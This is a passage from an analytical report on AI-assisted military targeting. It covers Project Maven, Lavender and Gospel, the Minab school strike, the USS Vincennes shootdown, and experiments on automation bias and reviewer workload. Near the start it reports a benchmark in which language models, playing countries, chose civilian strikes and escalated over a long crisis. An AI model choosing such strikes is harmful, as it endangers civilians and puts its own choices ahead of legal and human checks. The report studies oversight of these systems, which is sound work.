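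Tests that ask only single questions could miss this rise over time, because a model that answers carefully at the start of a crisis may choose more harmful strikes twenty messages later.

The benchmark is limited as evidence about real headquarters. The models played whole countries and chose actions themselves, with no lawyer or commander to stop them. Drinkall used publicly available models and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The study compares models with one another, so it does not show whether they were worse than human planners. All three models are old as of late 2026, and their scores should not be applied to newer ones.

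The differences between models matter more than the scores. LLaMA 3.1 chose nearly four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini 2.5, and Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. A force using Maven would therefore have to repeat such a test whenever it changed language models.

### The USS *Vincennes*

No AI was involved when the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* misread accurate sensor data and shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed its findings in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

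The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one around the Fourth of July weekend. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield, and another American ship had warned off an F-14 the day before. After an attack on the USS *Stark*, commanders had new rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

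That morning Iranian gunboats fired on the *Vincennes*'s helicopter, and the ship began fighting them at close range. One of its guns had jammed, so the ship was turning sharply to keep the other pointed at the boats. During the fight, the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late, on a course towards the ship. The plane was inside a 20-mile-wide civilian air corridor but three or four miles from the centre line, which the ship's captain, Will Rogers, thought unusual for an airliner.

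The ship picked up a Mode III signal from the aircraft, which airliners send but military aircraft can send too. An operator then detected a military Mode II signal with a code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The airliner was not sending Mode II. The operator had pointed the equipment at the area around Bandar Abbas, and its range setting did not automatically follow a moving target, so it may have picked up a different aircraft on or near the airfield. One officer suggested the approaching aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room disputed the F-14 label.

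The aircraft did not answer repeated warnings, and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide after learning of it. The altitude reports he received were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then a crew member reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might, and Rogers gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds later. The airliner had actually been climbing, as Aegis recorded, and was nine miles away and above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that the crew also misread its speed, mistaking a slow aircraft for one flying as fast as a fighter.

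Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but investigators could not tell whether the four had reached that conclusion independently. If hearing the first report influenced how the other three read their screens, the captain was hearing one mistaken observation repeated, which is weaker evidence than four independent reports.

Crowe called the altitude error the most puzzling one but did not think any of the errors had decided the outcome. Without the F-14 label, he wrote, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew would probably have acted the same way. A climbing aircraft at that height could still have attacked. He put most of the blame on Iran and concluded that Rogers had acted as the country expected.

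Crowe was judging forces under his own chain of command, and he mostly weighed the errors one at a time. A military signal, a hostile label and a reported descent are more persuasive together than alone, and all three were wrong or unsupported. He may still be right that correcting one of them would not have saved the airliner. If so, the main cause was the initial "assumed hostile" label, because the crew then had to prove the aircraft harmless within minutes. *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* (Los Angeles Times) reports that Crowe said at the time that the captain never received the clear evidence he thought he needed to rule out an attack.

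Crowe noted that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft and that this was left to human judgement. He recommended that its large display show whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending", and the U.S. Department of Defense document adds that the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. A clearer display could well have prevented the altitude mistake, but it would not have changed the aircraft's initial label or given Rogers more than five minutes.

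## The person who approves: time, workload and deference

Captain Rogers had less than five minutes to judge one aircraft during a gun battle. An officer who approves targets from a headquarters is rarely in such danger, but may have to judge dozens of cases in a day, each with a recommendation attached. To refuse a target, the officer needs time, evidence and a willingness to disagree with the recommendation.

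### What the officer has to check

Before approving a strike on the truck beside the houses, an officer would need answers to at least five questions. The right-hand column of the table describes a sparse screen, the kind that public demonstrations of Maven suggest. A real headquarters may show the officer more.

| Question | What would answer it | What a sparse screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the right object or person? | Earlier sightings, and other things the tubes could be | A yellow box and the label "launcher" |
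| Is it a military target? | Who is using the truck, and for what | The same label |
| Which civilians are nearby? | A recent look at the houses and the road, and the reach of the explosion | The houses on a map |
| How old is the evidence? | The time of each image and signal | The latest known position |
| What else could the force do? | A smaller weapon, a delay or another target | A ranked list of weapons |

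Analysts and lawyers do most of this work, and the officer relies on them. But the officer has to see enough of it to notice when an answer is missing.

An article in the online defence journal War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which the system shows the commander a single "best" target after earlier steps have filtered out the competing explanations. The commander then approves or refuses that target. Telling officers to be more sceptical does not solve this, because a sceptical officer may still not know that another analyst thought the tubes were pipes. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* similarly warns that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

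An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, presents the reviewer's job as a dilemma. Redoing the software's work cancels out much of the time it saved, but reviewers who don't redo it add little. The article concedes that a quick look can catch obvious errors, especially ones no human would make, but argues that nobody can verify the machine's reasoning at that speed.

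The dilemma is weaker where checking a target is much easier than finding it. Software may have to search 10,000 images to find the truck, while an analyst may need only a minute with one good image to see that the tubes are pipes. The dilemma is much stronger when the target is a person. If a program classifies a man as a fighter from hundreds of small facts about his phone and contacts, no single picture will show whether he is one.

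### How many reviewers a list of targets needs

Suppose a force wants to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours, about Maven's daily capacity before language models, by Manson's figure. The force would have to approve one every 86 seconds on average. If each review takes 30 minutes, it needs 500 hours of reviewers' time, or about 21 people working nonstop for all 24 hours. At 20 seconds each, one person could finish the list in under six hours.

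The next table shows how many reviewers are needed if each works an eight-hour shift. The first row uses the average rate of American strikes in the war with Iran, and the last row uses Manson's figure for Maven with language models.

| Targets a day | 20 seconds each | 5 minutes each | 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 1 | 4 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 11 | 63 |
| 5,000 | 4 | 53 | 313 |

Half an hour is only an assumption, since reviewing a tank in open country may take less time and reviewing a person in a block of flats could take days. Still, 22 reviewers is few for a force with more than 100,000 Maven users, although few of those users would have the training or authority to approve a strike.

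Average workload also understates the number of reviewers needed at peak times. If half of the 1,000 nominations arrive within four hours and the force wants to clear them in that time, it needs 63 people reviewing at once. With fewer reviewers, either nominations wait or, as in the linked-cycle models, each review gets shorter.

A high strike rate does not prove that anyone hurried the approvals. On the first day of a war, a force may attack targets that its staff spent months reviewing. If the staff had already approved 900 of 1,000 targets, only 100 would need review that day. Seven people working eight-hour shifts could do that, at half an hour per target. But somebody still has to check the targets approved earlier again before the strike, because a building that was a headquarters in January may be a shelter by March.

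Even careful approval of every target may not limit the total destruction. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, contrasts a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. At half an hour per target, review takes 50 hours a year in the first case and 25 hours a day in the second. Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, argues that armies used to leave many lawful targets alone partly because they could not find or attack them all. An officer may approve each target correctly without anyone asking whether the force should attack so many.

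### What experiments say about deference

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to trust it. Experiments have found both, and either can be dangerous.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

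Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, people who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Participants were more willing to follow a well-tested human than a well-tested AI, but preferred a half-tested AI to a half-tested human.

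Switching is not the same as automation bias, because the advice was often correct. The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, where guessing would give 2.5, so many had good reason to take advice from almost anyone. The experiment is better evidence about who takes a machine's advice than about how often trained staff accept its mistakes.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put participants through a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

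In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in these cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67 per cent of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. A talking humanoid had only slightly more influence than a machine that displayed its answer in a text box, so a plain screen would not remove the problem.

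These participants had no military training and no time limit. They also could not check their answers, because the symbol had disappeared from the image. An analyst with the original video is better able to check. Participants who deferred had been less sure of their first answer than those who did not, which suggests that people are most likely to defer when they have little evidence of their own.

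#### Experiments with cadets and military personnel

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as skill at the task, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

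Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure may overstate their aversion to AI advice. The number of trials is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it may include rounds where the participant had nothing to change because the AI agreed with their first answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

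The cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, although its advice in the experiment was right or wrong at random whatever the description. Kahn and colleagues see this difference as well-calibrated trust, but it would be so only if the description were accurate. An officer who relies on a supplier's claims about testing could likewise trust a program that does badly in a new place.

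They also cite the USS *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the result. The official investigation does not support this, since the crew, not Aegis, was responsible for identifying the type of aircraft.

The largest study of military personnel offers evidence against automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Shereshevsky built a replica of a targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, according to the abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came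 from human intelligence officers. More detailed information eliminated the difference.

This is important evidence against the assumption that soldiers simply follow machine advice, but comparing approval rates for human and machine advice does not show whether people catch bad recommendations from either source. A staff that approved 80 per cent of human nominations and 70 per cent of machine ones would show aversion to machine advice, even if half of the nominations were wrong.

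Cadets in a timed exercise and soldiers answering a survey are not in the same situation as an officer near the end of a shift. The aircraft experiments had 10 rounds and the drone experiments had 12, so they cannot show how carefully someone reviews the hundredth case of the day. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, found that automatic cues did not improve performance when people were alert. When people were tired, their detection with the cues did not decline, but they became more confident in their false alarms.

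Newer forms of advice may affect people differently. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, many participants questioned whether a robot adviser understood morality, and none described following it blindly. These were self-reports, however, and people may not notice when advice has influenced them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians deferred to a language model even when its diagnosis was wrong. Fluent text may be harder to resist than a label, but the trial did not involve targeting.

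Another kind of automation bias is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. Kahn and colleagues could not test for it, because participants without advice had no chance to change their answer. In the truck example, an officer might approve the strike because no alert mentioned the family walking up the road.

### Lavender and Gospel

Much of the public evidence about how people approve targets in a real war concerns Israel's operations in Gaza, and people with access to the same systems describe them very differently. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system to mark tens of thousands of people as suspects, with little human oversight. It relied on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

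According to an extract in Longreads (2024), the army did not require officers early in the war to check why Lavender had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the person was male. In a Guardian report republished by Ednews, an officer who handled "dozens" of targets every day said they added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

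Workload alone does not explain why the officer spent 20 seconds on each target. At that pace, 60 targets take 20 minutes, whereas an eight-hour shift would have allowed eight minutes for each. Other duties may have filled the rest of the day, or the officer's superiors may not have expected a longer review.

#### What a 10 per cent error rate would mean

Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* summarises Lavender's reported error rate as a "10% false positive rate", which probably means that about one in ten of the people on the list did not belong there. In statistics, the phrase would normally mean that Lavender wrongly flagged one in ten of the people who were not militants. Gaza has roughly a million adults, so that would have produced about 100,000 wrong names, far more than the total on the reported list.

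According to a passage from *Black Box Warfare* that a reader quotes on Schneier's blog, Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets. By that count, about 3,700 of them would have been errors. Checking for a male voice or name would catch a woman on the list but not a misidentified man. Reviewing all 37,000 for half an hour each would take 18,500 hours, or a little over three weeks for 100 analysts on eight-hour shifts.

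The Washington Post's investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, describes Gospel, a separate system, as machine-learning software that draws on hundreds of predictive algorithms, and reports that Israel used it to refill its bank of targets. Tal Mimran, an Israeli legal scholar, told AFCEA, a military communications association, that Gospel comes at the end of a chain in which one system, the Alchemist, collects information and another, Fire Factory, sorts it into possible threats and targets. An officer who reviews Gospel's output therefore sees only what the earlier systems passed on.

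#### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is a terrorist. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Fortune said it could not verify the unnamed officers' accounts. The IDF says its rules require a trained human analyst to identify every target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it. It told the Post that its tools had reduced collateral damage and made the human-led process more accurate.

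Mimran and another Israeli academic, Gal Dahan, describe Lavender and Gospel as a very early part of the process. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), they say that lawyers and more senior intelligence officers later examine the recommendations in a "target room". If that happened for every target, the 20 seconds might have covered only one step of the review.

Kahn and colleagues go further, saying in a footnote that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. They cite the Post's investigation but present no evidence of their own.

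The written rules and the officers' accounts could both be accurate, because a rule can require an officer to approve each target without specifying how long the officer must spend on it. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the main decision was the commanders' choice of how many errors to accept, and more sceptical officers at the end of the process would not have changed it unless they had the authority to apply a stricter standard.

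Before the war, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, wrote about a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, according to the copy of Abraham's report in the AI Incident Database. This suggests that at least one senior officer saw approval as a delay to reduce. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that Israel used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy.

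IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Mediterranean research institute, argues that the number of targets Israel struck, especially in the first weeks, suggests that people did not meaningfully control every stage. The number alone is weak evidence, because many of the first strikes may have been on targets from an older list. It is stronger evidence for the later period, when Israel was using Gospel to find new targets.

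More allegations have appeared recently. Refusenik's *Israeli Whistleblowers Expose the Machinery of Algorithmic Slaughter* (2026) reports that 24 Israeli intelligence personnel speak in the documentary *NAZA*, and that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu is demanding criminal indictments. Refusenik is an activist site, so its summary needs checking against the film and official records. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found Lavender violates humanitarian law.

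In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. On this view, the approvals mattered because each one left a record that somebody had decided. The system's logs could help test both this claim and the military's denial, since they might show how long each officer had a case open, which evidence they looked at and how many nominations they refused.

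### What could help

Hiring more reviewers is the simplest remedy, and the arithmetic above is the main argument for it. It works only if commanders use the extra staff to spend more time on each target rather than to review more targets. Even then, reviewers can't consider evidence that isn't shown to them.

A second approval helps if the second reviewer can make different mistakes from the first. Suppose 20 of 200 nominations are wrong, and each reviewer catches half of the errors they see. The first reviewer misses ten. A second reviewer who works independently reduces that to five, but one who trusts the first reviewer's decisions leaves all ten.

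In the drone experiments, participants kept their answer about 98 per cent of the time when the robot agreed with them, and their confidence rose by about 16 points, even though the robot agreed at random. A second reviewer may react similarly to a colleague's approval. Hiding the first decision until the second reviewer has decided would be safer.

Showing people how uncertain an AI is has had mixed results. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites several studies in which numerical confidence scores and explanations based on features of the data did not reliably stop people from trusting an AI too much, and sometimes made the problem worse. Written explanations helped non-experts detect disinformation, but also led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong.

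The Israeli experiments partly fit this pattern, because more information made people more willing to approve strikes recommended by an AI. This helps only if the recommendations are good. The article in War on the Rocks proposes requiring systems to show competing explanations and alternative targets, even when this takes longer. For the truck, the officer could check "possibly pipes, seen at a building site on Tuesday" but not "87 per cent launcher".

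Deliberate delay has some experimental support. *Human-AI Complementarity* reports that requiring people to decide before they see the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance. Holbrook and colleagues recommend trying this for decisions about killing, and cite an experiment in which similar methods worked for planning healthy meals. But their participants had decided before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it when it disagreed. A delay is more likely to help if the officer has a task to do during it, such as watching the original video or writing down what would show that the label is wrong.

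Supervisors can also insert test cases with known answers, much as airport security services add images of fake weapons to the X-rays their staff inspect. A headquarters might include the pipe truck among its real nominations and see who approves it. The software would have to prevent any test from reaching a weapon. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Regular tests might therefore keep reviewers alert as well as measure their performance.

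A few tests are not enough to measure rare mistakes. A reviewer who catches all of 20 wrong nominations could still miss about one in seven in the long run. To be reasonably confident that the miss rate is below one in 100, a supervisor would need about 300 tests without a miss. At half an hour each, these would take 150 hours, so it makes more sense to spread them across a team over several months.

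The evidence for training is encouraging but indirect. The West Point cadets followed bad advice less often than civilians, even after the researchers adjusted for knowledge of AI and skill at the task. But West Point selects its students, and the civilians had taken the test three years earlier, so training may not explain the difference. In the nine-country study, people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to follow its advice, which is a reason to be careful with short courses. Training on a specific system's known errors might work better than a general introduction.

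The Cipher Brief article recommends slowing the system or narrowing its scope wherever reviewers cannot keep up, or admitting that it is effectively autonomous. Slowing it requires a limit on nominations, set by the time available for review. Ten qualified officers on eight-hour shifts can review 160 targets a day if each review takes half an hour. If the software nominates 500, the commander has to find more reviewers or let 340 wait.

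## Feedback after the strike and the record of civilian harm

An officer who approves a strike finds out whether the decision was right only if somebody checks what happened and reports back. An F-86 pilot could see for himself whether the MiG was falling. After a missile strike, analysts have to obtain new images, work out what the missile hit and who was there, and report their findings to everyone whose work led to the decision.

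### How results get back

US forces start with a battle damage assessment, which has three stages, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the strike hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, study all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence to establish what happened and how it affected the wider mission.

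A strike on the wrong target can look like a success at first. If the truck beside the houses was carrying pipes, a photograph of the wreck would still show that the rocket hit the truck. Somebody has to ask separately whether the truck was a launcher and whether the strike hurt anyone in the houses.

Civilian harm is hard to see from the air because people may be inside a building before a strike and under rubble after it. Much of the evidence comes from survivors, hospitals and journalists, whom the military may not believe. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes one such case from 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. A vision model from Project Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third,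 Barakat, who told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home. The military rejected his claim. It later opened a second review but never released the results.

The model correctly detected a vehicle, but the dispute is about who was in it, which a box on a screen cannot show. If Barakat's account is true but the military's file lists the men as fighters, anyone who later uses that file to train or test software will be using incorrect data.

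Once a force accepts that it made a mistake, it still has to correct the cause. If a database entry was wrong, somebody must correct it and every target list that copied it, and search for other entries with the same fault. If a vision model mislabelled an object, engineers need the original image with the right label. They then have to retrain the model, test it and send the new version to every headquarters that uses it.

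### Why the answer comes late

The people who plan strikes have a deadline, a large staff and software built for the purpose. Assessing a strike afterward requires some of the same equipment, and a drone that stays over a wreck cannot look for the next target. An assessment can also show that a commander's own staff made a fatal error, which gives the command a reason to delay the assessment or keep it secret.

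U.S. officials can take a long time to acknowledge civilian deaths. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (August 2026) reported that a Pentagon review for Congress had recognised those deaths, which resulted from strikes in Yemen in 2025. The public acknowledgement came at least seven months after the strikes.

Commanders can get a count of targets struck almost immediately, and they may treat it as the measure of success. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, said that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. In July, Admiral Cooper reportedly told Washington that US forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets in Iran. Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in late November.

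The number of strikes a force carries out before it learns the result of the first equals its daily strike rate multiplied by the delay in days. Suppose one target in 100 has the same hidden fault, such as an outdated database entry. The table shows how many of these targets the force would attack, on average, before the first result arrived.

| Strikes a day | Result after 1 day | Result after 1 week | Result after 4 months |
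|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 12 |
| 100 | 1 | 7 | 120 |
| 340 | 3 | 24 | 408 |

Quick feedback helps most with errors that share a cause. If a missile hits the wrong building because of an old database entry, the staff can stop and check every entry of the same age. If it misses because a fin broke, they learn little about their other targets.

A force can limit the damage by attacking a few targets of one kind and waiting for the results before it attacks the rest. This is least practical at the start of a war, when commanders want to hit aircraft and launchers before the enemy moves them. In an opening attack of 1,000 strikes in a day, the staff can learn almost nothing from one strike before the next, so they have to find the errors beforehand. But buildings cannot move, so commanders could delay attacking many of them until the staff have checked them.

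### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Much of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has not published its investigation.

#### What the public evidence shows

The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children, but the exact number is uncertain. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) put the toll at 175 or more. According to CNN, Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

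The school had once shared a compound with an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that examined commercial satellite images. The walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the base appear to have been complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

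The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but there is strong evidence that it fired the missiles. Turse reported on 11 March that an early Pentagon inquiry had found a "targeting error" by the US military. CNN's sources said that the first two stages of the damage assessment, which analysts finished within a week, also indicated that the United States was responsible. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission reached the same conclusion.

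#### What officials told reporters

Officials described several failures, some of them years old. US databases still listed the whole compound as a military site. One analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, and the note never reached the people who prepared the strike.

*知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, relays what three people told CNN about the weeks before the war. Both US target databases, the older Modernized Integrated Database and its replacement, MARS, also carried a more general warning that staff had to update information on Iranian targets before using it. Senior commanders allegedly disregarded this warning to save time.

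According to the same account, Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for more targets. Staff updated the records on missile launchers and aircraft first, because these posed the most immediate threat. Many lower-priority records were still out of date when the war began, and some of the intelligence was ten years old. A newer image, from December 2025, apparently showed many people playing in the school's yard.

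Bloomberg's sources also blamed excessive trust in Maven. Staff entered the Minab site into the system with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Torpey reports that some users expected Maven to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence, although it is unclear why. Work on target lists that had taken hours now took minutes, and the pace of the opening attack left less time for further checks.

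#### What Palantir, Anthropic and the government say

Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that there was no evidence of this and that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data.

Anthropic's role is less clear. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) explains that Claude, working inside Maven, helped planners sort information and prioritize targets. That does not establish that anyone used Claude on the Minab site. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

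President Trump said in March that he believed Iran had hit the school with an inaccurate weapon. He later said in an interview that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. A senior official told Bloomberg that the United States "does not target civilians".

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The mission is not a court, and the Pentagon declined to comment on its report.

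If the officials' accounts are accurate, the wrong entry and the warning about it both existed before anyone put the site into Maven. Staff could have made the same mistake with paper files, but a slower process might have produced a shorter list for the first day, and a low-priority building might have been left until somebody checked a recent image. Maven's speed could therefore have contributed to the deaths even if the software worked as Palantir intended.

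#### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon announced an investigation in March, and the investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, which normally follows soon after a major strike. CNN's sources said Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with those involved, so only a handful of officers could read them. Commanders who were still attacking Iran could have used that information to avoid similar errors.

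A US official instead said that the investigation replaced the third stage because the case needed a body independent of Central Command and of the agencies that had helped with the strike. According to the official, the findings then needed more work because the failures went back years. One of CNN's sources replied that the two reviews could have run at the same time. Even if the official is right that an independent body should assign blame, other staff could have started checking old database entries without waiting for its findings.

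More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked in March what part Maven had played in the strike. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers again demanded the findings in July. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been almost complete for months. The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike.

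### Maven's first years in Somalia

One case cannot show whether AI makes civilian deaths more or less common. Shabibi tried to answer that question for Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's vision models in December 2017. He used records from Airwars, a group that documents civilian harm and has tracked alleged US strikes in the country since 2007. The Intercept also published the analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026).

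Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives figures comparing the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The last row of the table shows the number of deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, lowest estimate | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
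| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than the earlier strikes killed. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths came from a rise in deaths per strike.

The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), but this rise is weaker evidence than it looks. With numbers this small, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. The counts also depend on what local people and journalists were able to report.

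Other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The government loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be unharmed. It also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes and used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

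The comparison cannot separate Maven's effect from that of other factors. Maven may have caused some of the increase in strikes, since finding more targets was one of its purposes. But the Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used it, so outsiders cannot compare strikes made with and without it. The Intercept article is more careful than its headline suggests, and acknowledges that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible".

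A better study would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. Failing that, researchers could compare Somalia with a place where the United States loosened the rules but did not introduce Maven. Either result would apply only to the vision models of 2017. Journalist Katrina Manson reports in her book on the project that the first models correctly detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and at times fewer than 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there.

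### Evidence that AI reduces harm

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, and the IDF has said that its own tools reduced collateral damage. Neither statement came with figures that outsiders could check.

The best direct evidence comes from the aftermath of Minab. Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies or facts that would rule the target out. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. This is plausible because software can compare thousands of records with recent images without tiring. It would be especially useful for finding a note like the one from 2019, if it had access to the system containing the note.

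But the source did not say how many anomalies the functions had caught, how many they had missed or whether any strike would have gone ahead without them. The Air Force's planning experiments are better documented, but they did not measure harm to civilians.

The Pentagon could test the new functions without risking lives by running them on the records of several hundred past strikes, using only the information available before each one. Staff would then count how many known mistakes the software flagged and how many sound targets it flagged wrongly. The Pentagon should also test a much simpler safeguard, a rule that blocks strikes on any building without a recent image. This rule would not need AI, and it could have stopped the Minab strike if commanders had been unable to waive it.

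Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such accidents often began with false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies existing procedures can make the same error faster. He thinks forces could ask for tools to prevent civilian harm but rarely do. He sees the biggest risk as "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

### Why Aegis is easier to investigate

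Investigators can use the Aegis log to check whether an aircraft met the system's one simple criterion. Ling adds that responsibility for firing ultimately rests with the ship's commander. The commander, the data, the display and the weapon are all on the same ship.

The log helped investigators after the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, because it contradicted the crew's report that the plane was descending. The Pentagon's investigation report is dated 18 August 1988, less than seven weeks after the shooting. But the log could not show why the crew made the mistake, and Ling accepts that confusion in war can obscure what happened even when the logs are good.

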